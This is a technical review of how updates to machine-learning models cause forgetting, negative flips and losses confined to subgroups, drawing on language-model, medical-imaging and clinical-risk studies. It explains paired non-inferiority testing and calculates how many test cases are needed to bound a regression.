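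Shenfeld and colleagues measured the divergence on prompts from the new task, so a developer needs no old data. In a toy problem, a small network that could recognise digits and clothing learned to sort digits into odd and even. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while changes in the weights explained only 34% to 58%. The researchers then worked out which correct labels would move the network's outputs least and used them for supervised fine-tuning. This caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which supports their view that how far the outputs move matters more than the training method. Reinforcement learning tends to move them less because it can only strengthen answers the model already produces. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

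In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights to follow instructions, answer knowledge questions or solve arithmetic puzzles. When they trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model on knowledge questions, supervised fine-tuning raised its score on them by 11.1 points but lowered its average score on other tasks by 38.5 points. Reinforcement learning raised the knowledge score by 14.6 points with no measurable loss on the other tasks.

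They disagree with Shenfeld and colleagues about how well KL divergence predicts forgetting. Across their models, methods and tasks, the correlation between the two was only 0.52, which corresponds to about 27% of the variation. For example, after supervised fine-tuning on instructions, one small Llama model had a divergence of 61 and lost 26.2 points on other tasks. After reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles, its divergence was higher, at 71, but it lost no points.

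Pooling such different tasks probably makes the predictor look worse than it is. In the two models for which Chen and colleagues list the figures, reinforcement learning had the smallest divergence and the smallest loss on every task. Between two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, however, the version that diverged more sometimes forgot less. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that more divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset and often with less on another, though each correlation rests on only six points. Like the drift that Paula and colleagues measured, a large divergence is a reason to look for losses but doesn't show how large they are. A divergence threshold taken from one task may also be meaningless on another.

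Chen and colleagues, like Shenfeld and colleagues, attribute reinforcement learning's advantage to on-policy data, and they show that supervised fine-tuning can benefit from it too. They had the model write fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data and trained it on the correct ones. The model did as well on the new task as with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with little or no forgetting. Using answers that the model had written only once, before training began, did not prevent forgetting as well. Staying close to the old model may also slow learning. In one experiment on science questions, *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's internal circuits but learned the new task more slowly.

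Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that earlier tests were too easy, because the models had probably already been trained on similar material. They trained models on five recent tasks, one after another. The tasks combine images and text, and include navigation, puzzles and financial charts. The table shows the results for a model with 4 billion weights. GRPO and GSPO are standard forms of reinforcement learning, and CPO is the researchers' own method.

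| Training method | Average accuracy just after learning each task | Average accuracy at the end | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 points |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 points |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | 6.5 points |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 14.1 points |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% | 2.4 points |

Reinforcement learning still lost less than supervised fine-tuning here, but its loss of 11 to 14 points is serious. This fits a simulation by Chen and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting as the new task moved further from what the model could already do. Its advantage seems to depend on how unfamiliar the new task is, which would explain most of the conflict.

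### Penalties for departing from the old model

The KL penalty in the table lowers the reward by a multiple of the divergence between the model's new and old outputs, so a change helps only if it adds more reward than the penalty removes. A small multiple restricts the model very little, and a very large one stops it learning. The usual version measures the divergence on prompts from the new task. Luo and colleagues object that forgetting happens on the old tasks, where the same update may have changed the outputs much more. In the table, the penalty reduced the loss from 10.9 to 6.5 points, but it did not consistently improve final accuracy across the three model sizes they tested. Chen and colleagues found that removing the penalty made little difference in all but one of their comparisons.

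A penalty can also apply to changes in the weights. Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues introduced in 2017, penalizes the squared change in each weight in proportion to that weight's importance to the old tasks. A weight is important if a small change in it strongly affects the old outputs. Training can still change unimportant weights freely, but estimating importance requires old data and extra computation.

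CPO avoids both by treating the weights that moved most during training on each task as the important ones and penalising any later movement in them. Nearly all of the accuracy gain came from the choice of weights. Protecting those weights gave a final accuracy of 67.3%, compared with 56.2% for protecting a random set of the same size and 55.9% for no protection.

Luo and colleagues also tested CPO, which is designed to prevent forgetting, on 11 benchmarks outside the training sequence. The average score rose from 59.5% for the original model to 64.3%, which they describe as broad retention of its abilities. But the average hid a large drop on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about real-world scenes, where accuracy fell from 68.2% to 49.4%. With GSPO, which has no protection against forgetting, it fell only to 59.9%.

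A penalty that ties a model to its starting point also can't protect anything the model learns later in the same update. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can lose abilities it gained during training even when the set of training questions never changes. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, the model learns from a question only if some of its answers are right and others wrong. Once it answers a question reliably, training no longer reinforces that answer, and updates from other questions can wear the ability away. If the model drifts so far that it never answers the question correctly, training has no right answer to reinforce.

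To separate this effect from the rest of reinforcement learning, the researchers saved the useful answers from a run and used them for supervised fine-tuning. One copy of the model was trained on the answers in their original order and another on the same answers shuffled. For each test question, they measured how far the model's final success rate fell below its best during training. The average drop was larger with the original order in all six comparisons. For a Llama model learning to program, it was 12.4 points with the original order and 4.3 with the shuffled order.

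Replay also helped during reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues stored the model's correct answers and kept training on them, favouring questions it often got wrong. Replay reduced the shortfall in seven of eight settings, from 5.7–17.5 points to 1.7–6.6. In the eighth, the model forgot little under ordinary training only because it stopped learning early, reaching 31.8% accuracy compared with 58.6% with replay. All these results concern the kind of task the model was practising, so they don't show whether replay protected unrelated abilities.

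### Training for agreement with the old version

In older research aimed directly at negative flips, Yan and colleagues proposed focal distillation. Ordinary distillation trains a new model to match an old model's outputs as well as the correct labels, so the new model can learn the old one's mistakes. Focal distillation gives more weight to matching the old model on examples it got right. Yan and colleagues also reduced flips with ensembles, which combine the outputs of several separately trained models. Each model makes some mistakes of its own, and averaging cancels many of them, so two ensembles disagree less than two single models, but using an ensemble requires running every model in it. Xie and colleagues applied both methods to language models.

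Weight interpolation sets each weight to a point between its old and new values, and needs no extra computation once the model is in use. A point near the old value gives few negative flips but little improvement, so the developer looks for one that keeps most of the gain. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* to reduce negative flips in text classifiers without giving up the new model's accuracy. The method may not work for larger changes, since Harmon and colleagues found that merging models did not reliably prevent forgetting in post-training.

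Two papers from 2024 brought the approach to modern language models. *MUSCLE*, by Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, addresses updates in which developers have to rebuild their task-specific models on a new base model. It trains a compatibility adapter using the outputs of both the old and new task models. This cut negative flips by up to 40% in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. *FlipGuard*, by Zhu, Liu and colleagues, addresses preference training. It uses a reward score to find examples on which the model has become worse during training, and pulls the model's outputs back towards the earlier version's on those examples only.

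Work on agreement in image classifiers has continued with *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026), which addresses updates that add new categories. New categories can crowd the old ones and cause flips among them. For language models, research on forgetting, such as the retention measurements by Cho and colleagues, now shares much of this aim. All these methods encourage agreement only on the examples available during training, so agreement on other examples depends on how well that carries over.

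### Predicting flips and falling back to the old model

If some flips will remain, a developer could keep the old version running and send it the requests that the new one is likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tested whether signals available at the time of the request can identify those requests well enough. They studied five main update pairs from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, all with 7 to 9 billion weights, on six benchmarks: two each for multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. Some signals use one version alone, such as its confidence in its answer. Others compare the two versions, such as how much more probability the new version assigns to its answer than the old version assigns to that same answer.

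Each signal's score was the chance that it ranked a randomly chosen negative flip as riskier than a randomly chosen case without one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. No signal was best everywhere. The new version's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and was usually enough for simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and programming, comparing the versions often added information, but a signal that helped with one update could hurt with another. Combining several comparisons rarely beat the best single one.

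The programming results rest on very few cases. On HumanEval, the smaller programming benchmark, the old versions had solved 43 to 125 of the problems included in the analysis, and each update broke 10 to 17 of them. On the other benchmark, each update broke 17 to 40. Sheng and Lu split each set into five parts for testing, which left as few as two broken problems in a part, so one or two problems could change which signal looked best.

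Most of these scores also depend on knowing which answers the old version got right, which a live system doesn't know. Without that information, the confidence signal's score on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro fell from 0.82–0.85 to 0.59–0.63. When the new version is unsure, the old version often got the question wrong too, so sending it back gains nothing. A measure of disagreement between the two versions' answer probabilities did better, scoring 0.67–0.77.

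Sheng and Lu then tried a fallback in three cases, sending the riskiest 10% of requests to the old version. The signals in the table compare the two versions, and the last column is relative to using the new version for every request.

| Update and task | Negative flips repaired | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, school mathematics | 26.7% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, programming | 30.8% | 0.0 points |
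| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2, programming | 29.4% | +1.8 points |

Each fallback repaired more than a quarter of the flips, but it also discarded right answers from the new version. At best, a fallback repaired five of 164 problems and broke two others. Even this result probably overstates the benefit, because Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results. Their signal for the Gemma update also needs the old version to answer every request before the system can choose between the answers, so the developer would pay to run both models all the time.

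### Why smaller losses do not amount to a limit

There is a mathematical route from staying close to the old model to an upper limit on the loss. Luo and colleagues prove that the change in average score on an old task is at most

B × √(H × D/2),

where B is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens (words or word fragments), and D is the average KL divergence per token on that task. The divergence must run from the old version to the new one, on answers the old version wrote.

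The limit is too loose for most practical purposes. Suppose each answer scores 0 or 1 and can run to 500 tokens. Guaranteeing a loss of no more than 5 points would require an average divergence per token of at most 0.00001. At 0.01, the formula allows a loss of more than 100 points, which is more than any model could lose. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a related limit that is proportional to the divergence on old prompts. That limit includes an unspecified constant and holds only approximately, for small updates, so it can guide training but doesn't give developers a number to rely on.

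Both limits also apply only to tasks for which the developer has prompts. Replay, gentler training and penalties can make losses on other abilities less likely, but none of them limits the loss of an ability that nobody has tested. The held-out tests by Cho and colleagues are good evidence that replay sometimes reduces such losses, but they covered only four tasks, and the fall on RealWorldQA came from a method that had raised the average over 11 tasks.

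## Studies of losses confined to one subgroup

Most experiments on forgetting sort test cases by task, but an update can make a system worse for some users without lowering any task score by much. Those users may share a characteristic that organisations routinely record, such as age, sex or ethnicity. Other subgroups are defined by the conditions in which a system operates, such as the hospital, the scanner, the language of a request or the product on a production line. Records often include these conditions too, but developers may not think to sort results by them. Some subgroups have no label because nobody has noticed what their cases have in common.

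A benchmark divided by task can miss all of these, since a subgroup's requests are usually spread across the tasks. Suppose speakers of one dialect write 4% of the requests in each of ten tasks, and an update lowers accuracy on their requests by 15 points. Each task score falls by 0.6 points, which looks like noise, and a small gain among everyone else would cancel it. If the benchmark has no requests in that dialect, the loss doesn't affect the scores. Thede and colleagues detected the damage that legal training had done to a model's performance in other languages only because they had included tests in those languages.

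### Hidden groups in medical images

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied unlabelled groups of patients for whom a model works badly. Their most striking example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a model already trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays and found that many of the cases it missed showed no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled each pneumothorax in the test set by whether a drain was visible.

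The researchers measured performance by AUC, the same kind of ranking score that Sheng and Lu used. Here it is the chance that the model rates a random image with the condition above a random image without it. The model scored 0.87 overall, 0.94 on cases with a drain and only 0.77 on cases without one. It had probably learned to recognise the drain, which is there because a doctor has already found the problem. Patients without a drain need detection most, since an untreated pneumothorax can kill, but they made up only 20% of the cases. (The three figures don't quite fit together. If both groups had been compared with the same healthy images, the overall AUC would be about 0.91, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.)

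The study tested only one version of the model. An update could widen such a gap even as the overall detection rate rose, because cases with drains make up four fifths of the total.

A model can also do worse on rare and subtle cases even without a misleading clue in the image. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined another model, which found 98.1% of 643 hip fractures but only about 90% of the 38 subtle ones.

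Compressing a network to reduce its size and running costs can have similar effects. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) removed many of the weights from image networks or stored the weights less precisely. Average accuracy barely changed, but the compressed networks did much worse on a narrow set of images. The researchers compared many copies of each network to separate the effect of compression from the usual disagreement between copies. Some of the affected images were ambiguous or mislabeled, so not every changed answer was a real loss. Many others were unusual, and a developer who checked only average accuracy would have missed the drop in performance on them.

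### Ten years of updates to surgical risk models

In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) followed a set of clinical models over ten years and compared versions of each model group by group, which researchers had rarely done. They used records of 1,739,666 operations at hospitals for US military veterans, 1,580,989 on men and 158,677 on women. They trained models on the 2013 records to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They left one copy of each model unchanged and adjusted another whenever its predicted risks drifted too far from the actual rates among all patients. This happened twice for death, four times for pneumonia and six times for readmission.

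Without updates, the accuracy gap between men and women grew in all three models. Updating brought the gap close to its starting level for readmission, slowed its growth for death and had no effect on it for pneumonia. The pneumonia model's accuracy also fell faster for Black patients than for White patients. Updating improved accuracy for both groups, but the gap that had opened between them remained.

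The results differed for calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match actual rates. In the unchanged pneumonia model, calibration got worse for men and stayed stable for women, which narrowed the gap between them. Updating the model improved calibration more for men than for women, so the gap in later years was wider than it would have been without updating. A developer who looked only at the gap could have rejected this update even though it left neither group worse off.

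The study provides better evidence that updates affect groups unevenly than it does of the size of the effects, because Davis and colleagues report the changes mainly through graphs and trend tests. Their updates also only recalibrated the predicted risks without retraining the underlying model, so they were less able to damage what the model had learned.

A gap can also shrink because one group is worse off. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, compared updated and unchanged models that predicted employment from US census records in 29 states. Updating narrowed the average gap in false positive rates between Black and White people by 0.69 percentage points, but raised the rate for Black people by 0.56 points. When the researchers weighted each record by the number of people it represented, the gap widened by 0.53 points instead.

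Small samples also distort gaps. Even if a model treats two groups equally, their rates in a sample will differ a little by chance, and a difference in either direction counts as a gap. In one of Ceross and Zhu's examples, the old model has a rate of 50% in both groups, and the new model has 50% in one and 55% in the other, so the true gap grows by 5 points. With 500 cases from the smaller group and 2,000 from the larger, the measured growth averages only about 3 points, because the old model appears to have a gap of about 2 points. Averaging over ten such samples reduces the noise but not the bias. Developers can avoid these problems by reporting the change in each group's score along with the gap.

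### An update that helped only patients with test results

An update can also create a new subgroup when a hospital adds a source of data, such as laboratory results, that exists for only some patients. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, simulated this with records of 78,475 emergency visits to one US hospital. Their model predicted which patients would be admitted, using the data available three hours after arrival, when 83% of visits had laboratory results. To separate the effect of adding those results from the effect of retraining, they compared the updated model with one retrained on the same patients using only the old kinds of data.

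Each model put the 20% of visits with the highest predicted risk on an alert list. The table shows the share of admitted patients who were on the list at this hospital and at a second one, where the researchers repeated the test on 100,000 visits. For the last column, the researchers kept the update but reserved some places on the list for patients without results.

| Admitted patients | Retrained on old data | Updated with laboratory results | Updated, with reserved places |
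|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital, no results | 18.8% | 4.2% | 18.7% |
| First hospital, all | 35.9% | 38.4% | 38.1% |
| Second hospital, no results | 22.6% | 4.9% | 22.4% |
| Second hospital, all | 37.8% | 40.6% | 40.1% |

After the update, the model found more admitted patients overall but far fewer of those without laboratory results. At the first hospital, each test set had about 889 of these patients, and the number on the list fell from about 167 to 38. This was a loss of 14.6 percentage points (95% interval 13.8 to 15.3), and the loss at the second hospital was 17.7 points (17.1 to 18.3). The intervals come from dividing the same records ten different ways, so they don't cover the uncertainty about other hospitals or future patients. The similar losses at the two hospitals are more reassuring about whether the result would hold elsewhere.

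In this test, the update had mostly learned, correctly, that patients without test results are usually at lower risk, and its predictions for them were more accurate on average. At the first hospital, 22.7% of these patients were admitted, while the retrained model had predicted 33.9% and the update 26.7%. Any harm would come from how the hospital uses the list. Doctors have often already begun investigating patients with results, so an early warning may matter more for those without. But some doctors may have ordered tests because they already expected to admit the patient, in which case the update partly learned to predict the doctors' decisions. The study used past records and could not show whether a missed alert would have harmed anyone.

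Counting reversals in patients' order within the group would not have been enough to find this loss. Siddappa and colleagues took pairs of patients whom the original model had ranked in the right order and counted how many the new version reversed. Among patients without results, the update reversed 5.7% of these pairs and ordinary retraining reversed 4.0%. They then tried an update that kept these patients in their original order, so no pairs were reversed. The list still included only 7.3% of the admitted patients without results, because patients with results had moved ahead of them.

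Reserving places on the list solved most of the problem with almost no drawback, but the benefit was slightly uneven. At the first hospital, the list included 14.2% of admitted Black patients without laboratory results after retraining, 3.9% after the update and 11.7% with reserved places. A team that checked only the overall rate for patients without results would have missed the remaining loss among Black patients.

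### Older products that stay in service

Manufacturers face this problem when old products remain in use alongside new ones, as with the 25 product configurations in Feuerriegel's study at Bosch. Recent data may contain few examples of an older configuration, so an update can improve a model's average performance on current production while causing it to miss more faults in older products. Each configuration therefore needs its own test result for as long as the factory makes it or machines use it.

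In *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026) used other manufacturing data from Bosch to test a form of replay that needs no stored records. Their method reconstructs examples of old data from the trained network's weights. They report large performance gains, but reconstructed examples make poor test data because they come from what the model has already learned. To check an old configuration, the company still needs some real records of it, though far fewer than it would for training.

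Even a small set of records may be hard to collect. *When the Cross-Silo Federation Goes Offline* (2026) uses data from 270 industrial welding cycles, divided among nine combinations of tool condition and surface condition. Only 36 test records belong to the older classes, so one mistake changes accuracy on those classes by 2.8 percentage points. *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for systems that inspect products for defects, found across several industrial datasets that the order in which products arrive can also matter.

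### Searching for groups without labels

Slice discovery finds groups of similar cases on which a model does badly, without the developer having to know in advance what the groups are. The developer first turns each test case into a vector, or list of numbers, so that similar cases have similar vectors. The numbers often come from inside the model, just before it gives its answer.

A clustering program then divides the cases into groups. In the common k-means method, the developer chooses the number of groups, and the program gives each group a centre. It assigns each case to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its cases, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. The developer ranks the groups by error rate and looks at cases from the worst groups to see what they have in common. To check an update, the developer can rank the groups by negative flip rate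 instead, which is the share of cases that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used k-means to cluster the pneumothorax cases. In the group with many errors, 17% of the images showed a drain, compared with 84% in the group with few. A person reviewing both groups would have had a good chance of spotting the difference. The method worked less well on X-rays of bones and joints, where metal implants strongly affected the model's performance but appeared in 29% of the images in one group and 26% in the other.

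Part of the difficulty is choosing the vectors. Training teaches a network to ignore details that don't help with its task, so its internal numbers may leave out the detail that causes some of its failures. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) therefore grouped chest X-rays by their amounts of fine and coarse detail, which can vary with the scanner and the processing. They also made random groups of the same sizes, with the same proportions of healthy and sick patients. AUC varied more between the real groups than between the random ones, sometimes nearly twice as much, so image detail did matter, although chance alone produced more than half as much variation.

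Chance also makes the worst group look worse than it is. Suppose an update breaks 10% of the cases in each of 20 groups, and the developer has 50 test cases from each. A group will have five negative flips on average, but the worst of the 20 will typically have just over nine, an apparent negative flip rate of more than 18%. That group was only unlucky, so the developer should expect five flips in 50 new cases from it. If the groups really do differ, the worst one is probably both harder hit than most and unlucky, so its measured rate still exaggerates the problem.

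The developer therefore has to confirm the result on fresh cases, keeping the group boundaries fixed and assigning each new case to the group it fits. If the developer forms new groups from the fresh cases or picks the worst group again, the same bias returns.

Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, define subgroups by recorded characteristics instead of clusters. Their method finds the characteristic most strongly linked to differences between predicted and actual outcomes, splits the patients at the point where the difference is greatest, then repeats the search within each part. It stops when no remaining link is strong enough after correcting for the number of characteristics tested. Because it splits repeatedly, it can find combinations that nobody thought to check, such as girls under 18. Across six models that predicted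 death after a heart attack, the method repeatedly found that performance differed by age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure.

These groups have plain descriptions, so a developer can apply the same rule to new patients and measure the difference again. Neher and Wolfson recommend doing this, and warn that results for the smallest groups may not replicate. If nobody has recorded which patients have a chest drain, for example, the method can't find the group without one, though clustering sometimes can.

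### How many groups to check

Siddappa and colleagues' results are a good reason to check many groups. The group that lost most from their update became distinct only when the developers added laboratory results, and it was not defined by age, sex or ethnicity. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), on finding subgroups in medical images when records are incomplete, also notes that the failures that matter to doctors don't always match the information developers have.

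Dividing data by subgroup quickly leaves too few cases to analyse. Even with 1.7 million operations, Davis and colleagues had too few patients outside the Black and White groups to compare them over time. Women were also a small share of the 2013 test set, and probably fewer than 30 of them died. The researchers estimated that the share of deaths the model correctly flagged was 8.6 percentage points higher among women than among men, but the 95% interval ran from 22.5 points lower to 21.5 points higher. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026), a study of treatment for opioid addiction, analysed only two of nine recorded racial categories because many of the others were too small.

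A narrow confidence interval can also make a result for a small group look more certain than it is. In the study by Siddappa and colleagues, each test set at the first hospital had about 15 admitted Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patients without laboratory results. The share of these patients on the alert list fell from 19.0% to 5.4%, or from about three patients to one. The reported 95% interval for the loss is 8.2 to 19.0 percentage points, but the ten test sets drew on the same 50 or so patients.

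Merging small groups gives larger samples, but a merged category such as "other" may combine people for whom the update had opposite effects. Checking more groups produces more false alarms, unless the developer requires stronger evidence for each group.

Some groups are hard to check because nobody recorded who belongs to them, and people may have good reasons not to disclose it. Sorting results by ethnicity or illness requires someone to hold sensitive records, and members of a very small group may be easy to identify. Privacy also limits who can repeat a study. Davis and colleagues could not publish the veterans' records, and researchers need approval and a signed agreement to use the emergency records that Siddappa and colleagues studied. Each hospital could instead run both versions of the model on its own patients and share only the totals for each group, leaving out any small enough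 to identify someone.

A sensible compromise is for the developer to choose, before seeing any results, the groups for which a loss would do the most harm, and to collect enough cases from each to estimate an upper limit on the loss. These should include any group that the update itself creates, such as patients without the new data. The developer can then search all other groups for losses, as long as it checks any apparent loss on new cases. Finding none is weak evidence that small groups are safe. *One Size Fits None* (2025) argues that a medical model can still be useful when it works less well for some patients, if its developers measure the difference and warn the people who use it.

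## How many cases it takes to bound the loss from one update

To put an upper limit on the loss from an update, a developer needs enough test cases that a good result is unlikely to be luck. The number needed depends on how large a loss is acceptable and on how many answers the update changes.

### Running both versions on the same cases

If a developer tests the old and new versions on different sets of 1,000 cases, one set may happen to be harder. Running both versions on the same cases removes this problem, and the remaining uncertainty comes only from the cases that one version gets right and the other gets wrong.

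The change in accuracy is the average score when each positive flip counts as +1, each negative flip as −1 and every other case as 0. If there are N cases and a share d of them flip in either direction, the standard error of the change (the typical size of the chance error) is roughly √(d/N) when the two versions are about equally accurate. Testing the versions on two separate sets of N cases would give a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/N), where p is the accuracy.

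The invented example at the start had 60 negative and 70 positive flips in 1,000 cases, and accuracy rose from 80% to 81%. The standard error of that change is 1.1 points, so the developer can be 95% confident that true accuracy has not fallen by more than 0.9 points. If each version had been tested on a separate set of 1,000 cases, the standard error would be 1.8 points and the limit 1.9.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined 40 comparisons between language models and found that pairing typically cut the number of cases needed by a factor of 2.15. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), pairing cut the number by a factor of about four, probably because a compressed model agrees with its original more often than two unrelated models agree with each other.

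McNemar's test uses only the flips. If an update has left accuracy unchanged, each flip is as likely to be negative as positive, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability that a fair coin would give at least as many negative flips as the update produced. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%. With 130 flips, as in the example, at least 75 would have to be negative for the result to be significant, which means a fall in accuracy of at least 2 points.

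In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) applied this test to compressed language models. Two variants of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model flipped nearly the same share of about 25,000 benchmark answers, 8.7% and 9.0%. The first was as accurate as the original, but the second was 0.8 points less accurate (p-value about 0.002%). The number of flips alone therefore doesn't show whether accuracy has fallen.

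Pairing can also reduce the work for experts. If the answers come in a fixed form, such as a diagnosis from a list, a case that gets the same answer from both versions can't be a flip. To measure the change in accuracy, experts need to check only the cases where the answers differ.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no loss"

A small test often misses even a large loss. A developer who releases every update that shows no statistically significant loss can therefore make approval easier by testing on fewer cases.

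*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives an example in which the new version is truly 20 points worse, the developer will accept a loss of 5 points, and the test is small enough to have a standard error of 10 points. A rule that blocks an update only when the test shows a statistically significant loss beyond the accepted 5 points would release this one 56% of the time.

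A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption, that the loss is at least as large as the margin. The developer fixes the margin, runs both versions, calculates an upper confidence limit for the loss, and releases the update only if that limit is below the margin. With a one-sided error rate of 5%, an update that is worse by at least the margin passes at most 5% of the time. The update in the example would pass less than 0.1% of the time.

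Drug regulators usually set the error rate at 2.5%. Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), illustrates the possible outcomes. In one example, a drug appears exactly as good as the older treatment but fails because the trial is too small to rule out an unacceptable difference. In another, the trial shows the drug is slightly worse, but it passes because the difference is smaller than the margin.

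Published comparisons of language models often use too few cases to show either that two models differ or that they perform about equally well. Singh gathered 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. With an equivalence margin of 2 points, 69% of the comparisons involving older community-made models showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence, as did 78% of those involving newer models from one vendor. Singh also audited 16 published claims that compression had done little or no harm and found that none had a numerical margin set in advance.

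The 5% error rate limits the share of unacceptable updates that pass the test. The share of approved updates that are unacceptable can be much higher. Suppose a developer tests 100 updates, of which 90 are worse than the old version by exactly the margin and 10 are as good as it. On average, 4.5 of the 90 will pass. If the test approves good updates 80% of the time, 8 of the 10 will pass, so more than a third of the approved updates will be unacceptable.

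A poor test also makes a false pass more likely. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns that a trial that can't detect differences makes treatments look more alike than they are. In a test of a model, the cause could be wrong answer keys or questions that are too easy. Kübler and colleagues ran one model ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions, and nearly half the questions were answered either correctly every time or incorrectly every time. If the results on half the cases in a test can't change, a 4-point loss on the other half lowers the overall score by only 2 points.

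### Choosing the margin

Choosing the margin requires a judgement about how much harm is acceptable. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a study of models that choose between actions, uses a margin of 2 points, the smallest its comparisons can support. It advises anyone for whom a wrong action would be much more harmful to choose a smaller margin, which would require more data. Widening the margin to suit the available cases would make the test easier to pass without making the loss any more acceptable.

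The people who choose the margin of acceptable loss should understand the consequences of mistakes, and the developer should not choose it alone. For a diagnostic tool, this means involving doctors and patients. In its 2005 guidance, the EMA required the margin to be justified on both clinical and statistical grounds and declined to give one rule for every situation. The margin should be set before anyone sees the results, since almost any update can pass if it is set afterwards.

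Margins from drug trials are a poor guide to setting the margin for a software update. Many of those trials aim to show that a new drug works at all, where giving patients a placebo would be unethical. The FDA therefore lets the margin be as large as the older drug's entire effect, though it usually expects a smaller one. A margin that large would let an update lose everything the old version had achieved.

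A single margin for accuracy can also hide a change in the kind of mistake. An updated cancer detector could miss more tumours but raise fewer false alarms, so that its overall accuracy stays within the margin. The developer can detect this by setting separate margins for patients with and without cancer, but each group then needs enough cases. If 5% of patients have cancer, the developer needs about 22,200 patients to find 1,110 who have it.

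### Calculating the number of cases

Suppose the new version is really just as good as the old one. The measured change will still vary around zero, with a standard error of about √(d/N). The test allows for this by subtracting z_α standard errors from the measured change, and the update passes if the result is above −m, where m is the margin. The developer also wants a good update to pass most of the time, even when its measured change falls somewhat below zero by chance. To give it the desired chance of passing, which statisticians call the power, the margin has to leave room for another z_β standard errors. Setting m equal to both allowances together and solving for N gives

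N = (z_α + z_β)² × d / m².

For a one-sided error rate of 5%, z_α is 1.645, and for 80% power, z_β is 0.842, so (z_α + z_β)² is about 6.18. In the light update by Cho and colleagues, 7.17% of the held-out answers flipped. Testing an update that flipped the same share would take about 4,430 cases for a 1-point margin and 1,110 for a 2-point margin. The table compares this with other flip rates.

| Share of answers that flip | 1-point margin | 2-point margin | 5-point margin | 10-point margin |
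|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8% (median for the newer compressed models in Singh's study) | 2,970 | 740 | 120 | 30 |
| 7.17% (light update by Cho and colleagues) | 4,430 | 1,110 | 180 | 44 |
| 13% (the invented example) | 8,040 | 2,010 | 320 | 80 |
| 26.4% (from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, in Sheng and Lu's test) | 16,320 | 4,080 | 650 | 160 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of cases needed. The figures are rough for a 10-point margin, the size used in the authorised change plan for the lung-scan software Fibresolve. At a flip rate of 7.17%, 44 cases would contain only about three flips, too few for the bell-curve approximation behind the formula. A developer with so few cases should use an exact calculation.

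A test's difficulty is a poor guide to how many cases it needs. GPQA consists of very hard science questions, but Singh calculates that testing a typical compressed model against a 2-point margin takes only 749 of them, compared with 2,164 questions from MMLU. GPQA needs fewer because compression flips 4.8% of its answers, compared with 14% on MMLU. Singh presents these sizes as enough to show that accuracy has neither fallen nor risen by more than 2 points. Showing both would take nearly 40% more cases at the same power, so the published sizes better fit a one-sided non-inferiority test, which checks only that accuracy has not fallen by more than the margin.

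The formula also assumes that the two versions are equally good. If the new version is actually half a point worse and the margin is 1 point, the true loss is only half a point below the margin, and the requirement rises from 4,430 cases to about 17,700. If the new version is 1 point better, 1,110 cases are enough.

The same numbers apply to every subgroup for which the developer wants a limit. In the invented example, 50 patients had scans from an older machine. If the update flips 13% of their results, a test on those 50 can reliably rule out only losses of about 13 points or more. Testing thousands of other patients doesn't tighten this limit unless the developer assumes the groups are similar.

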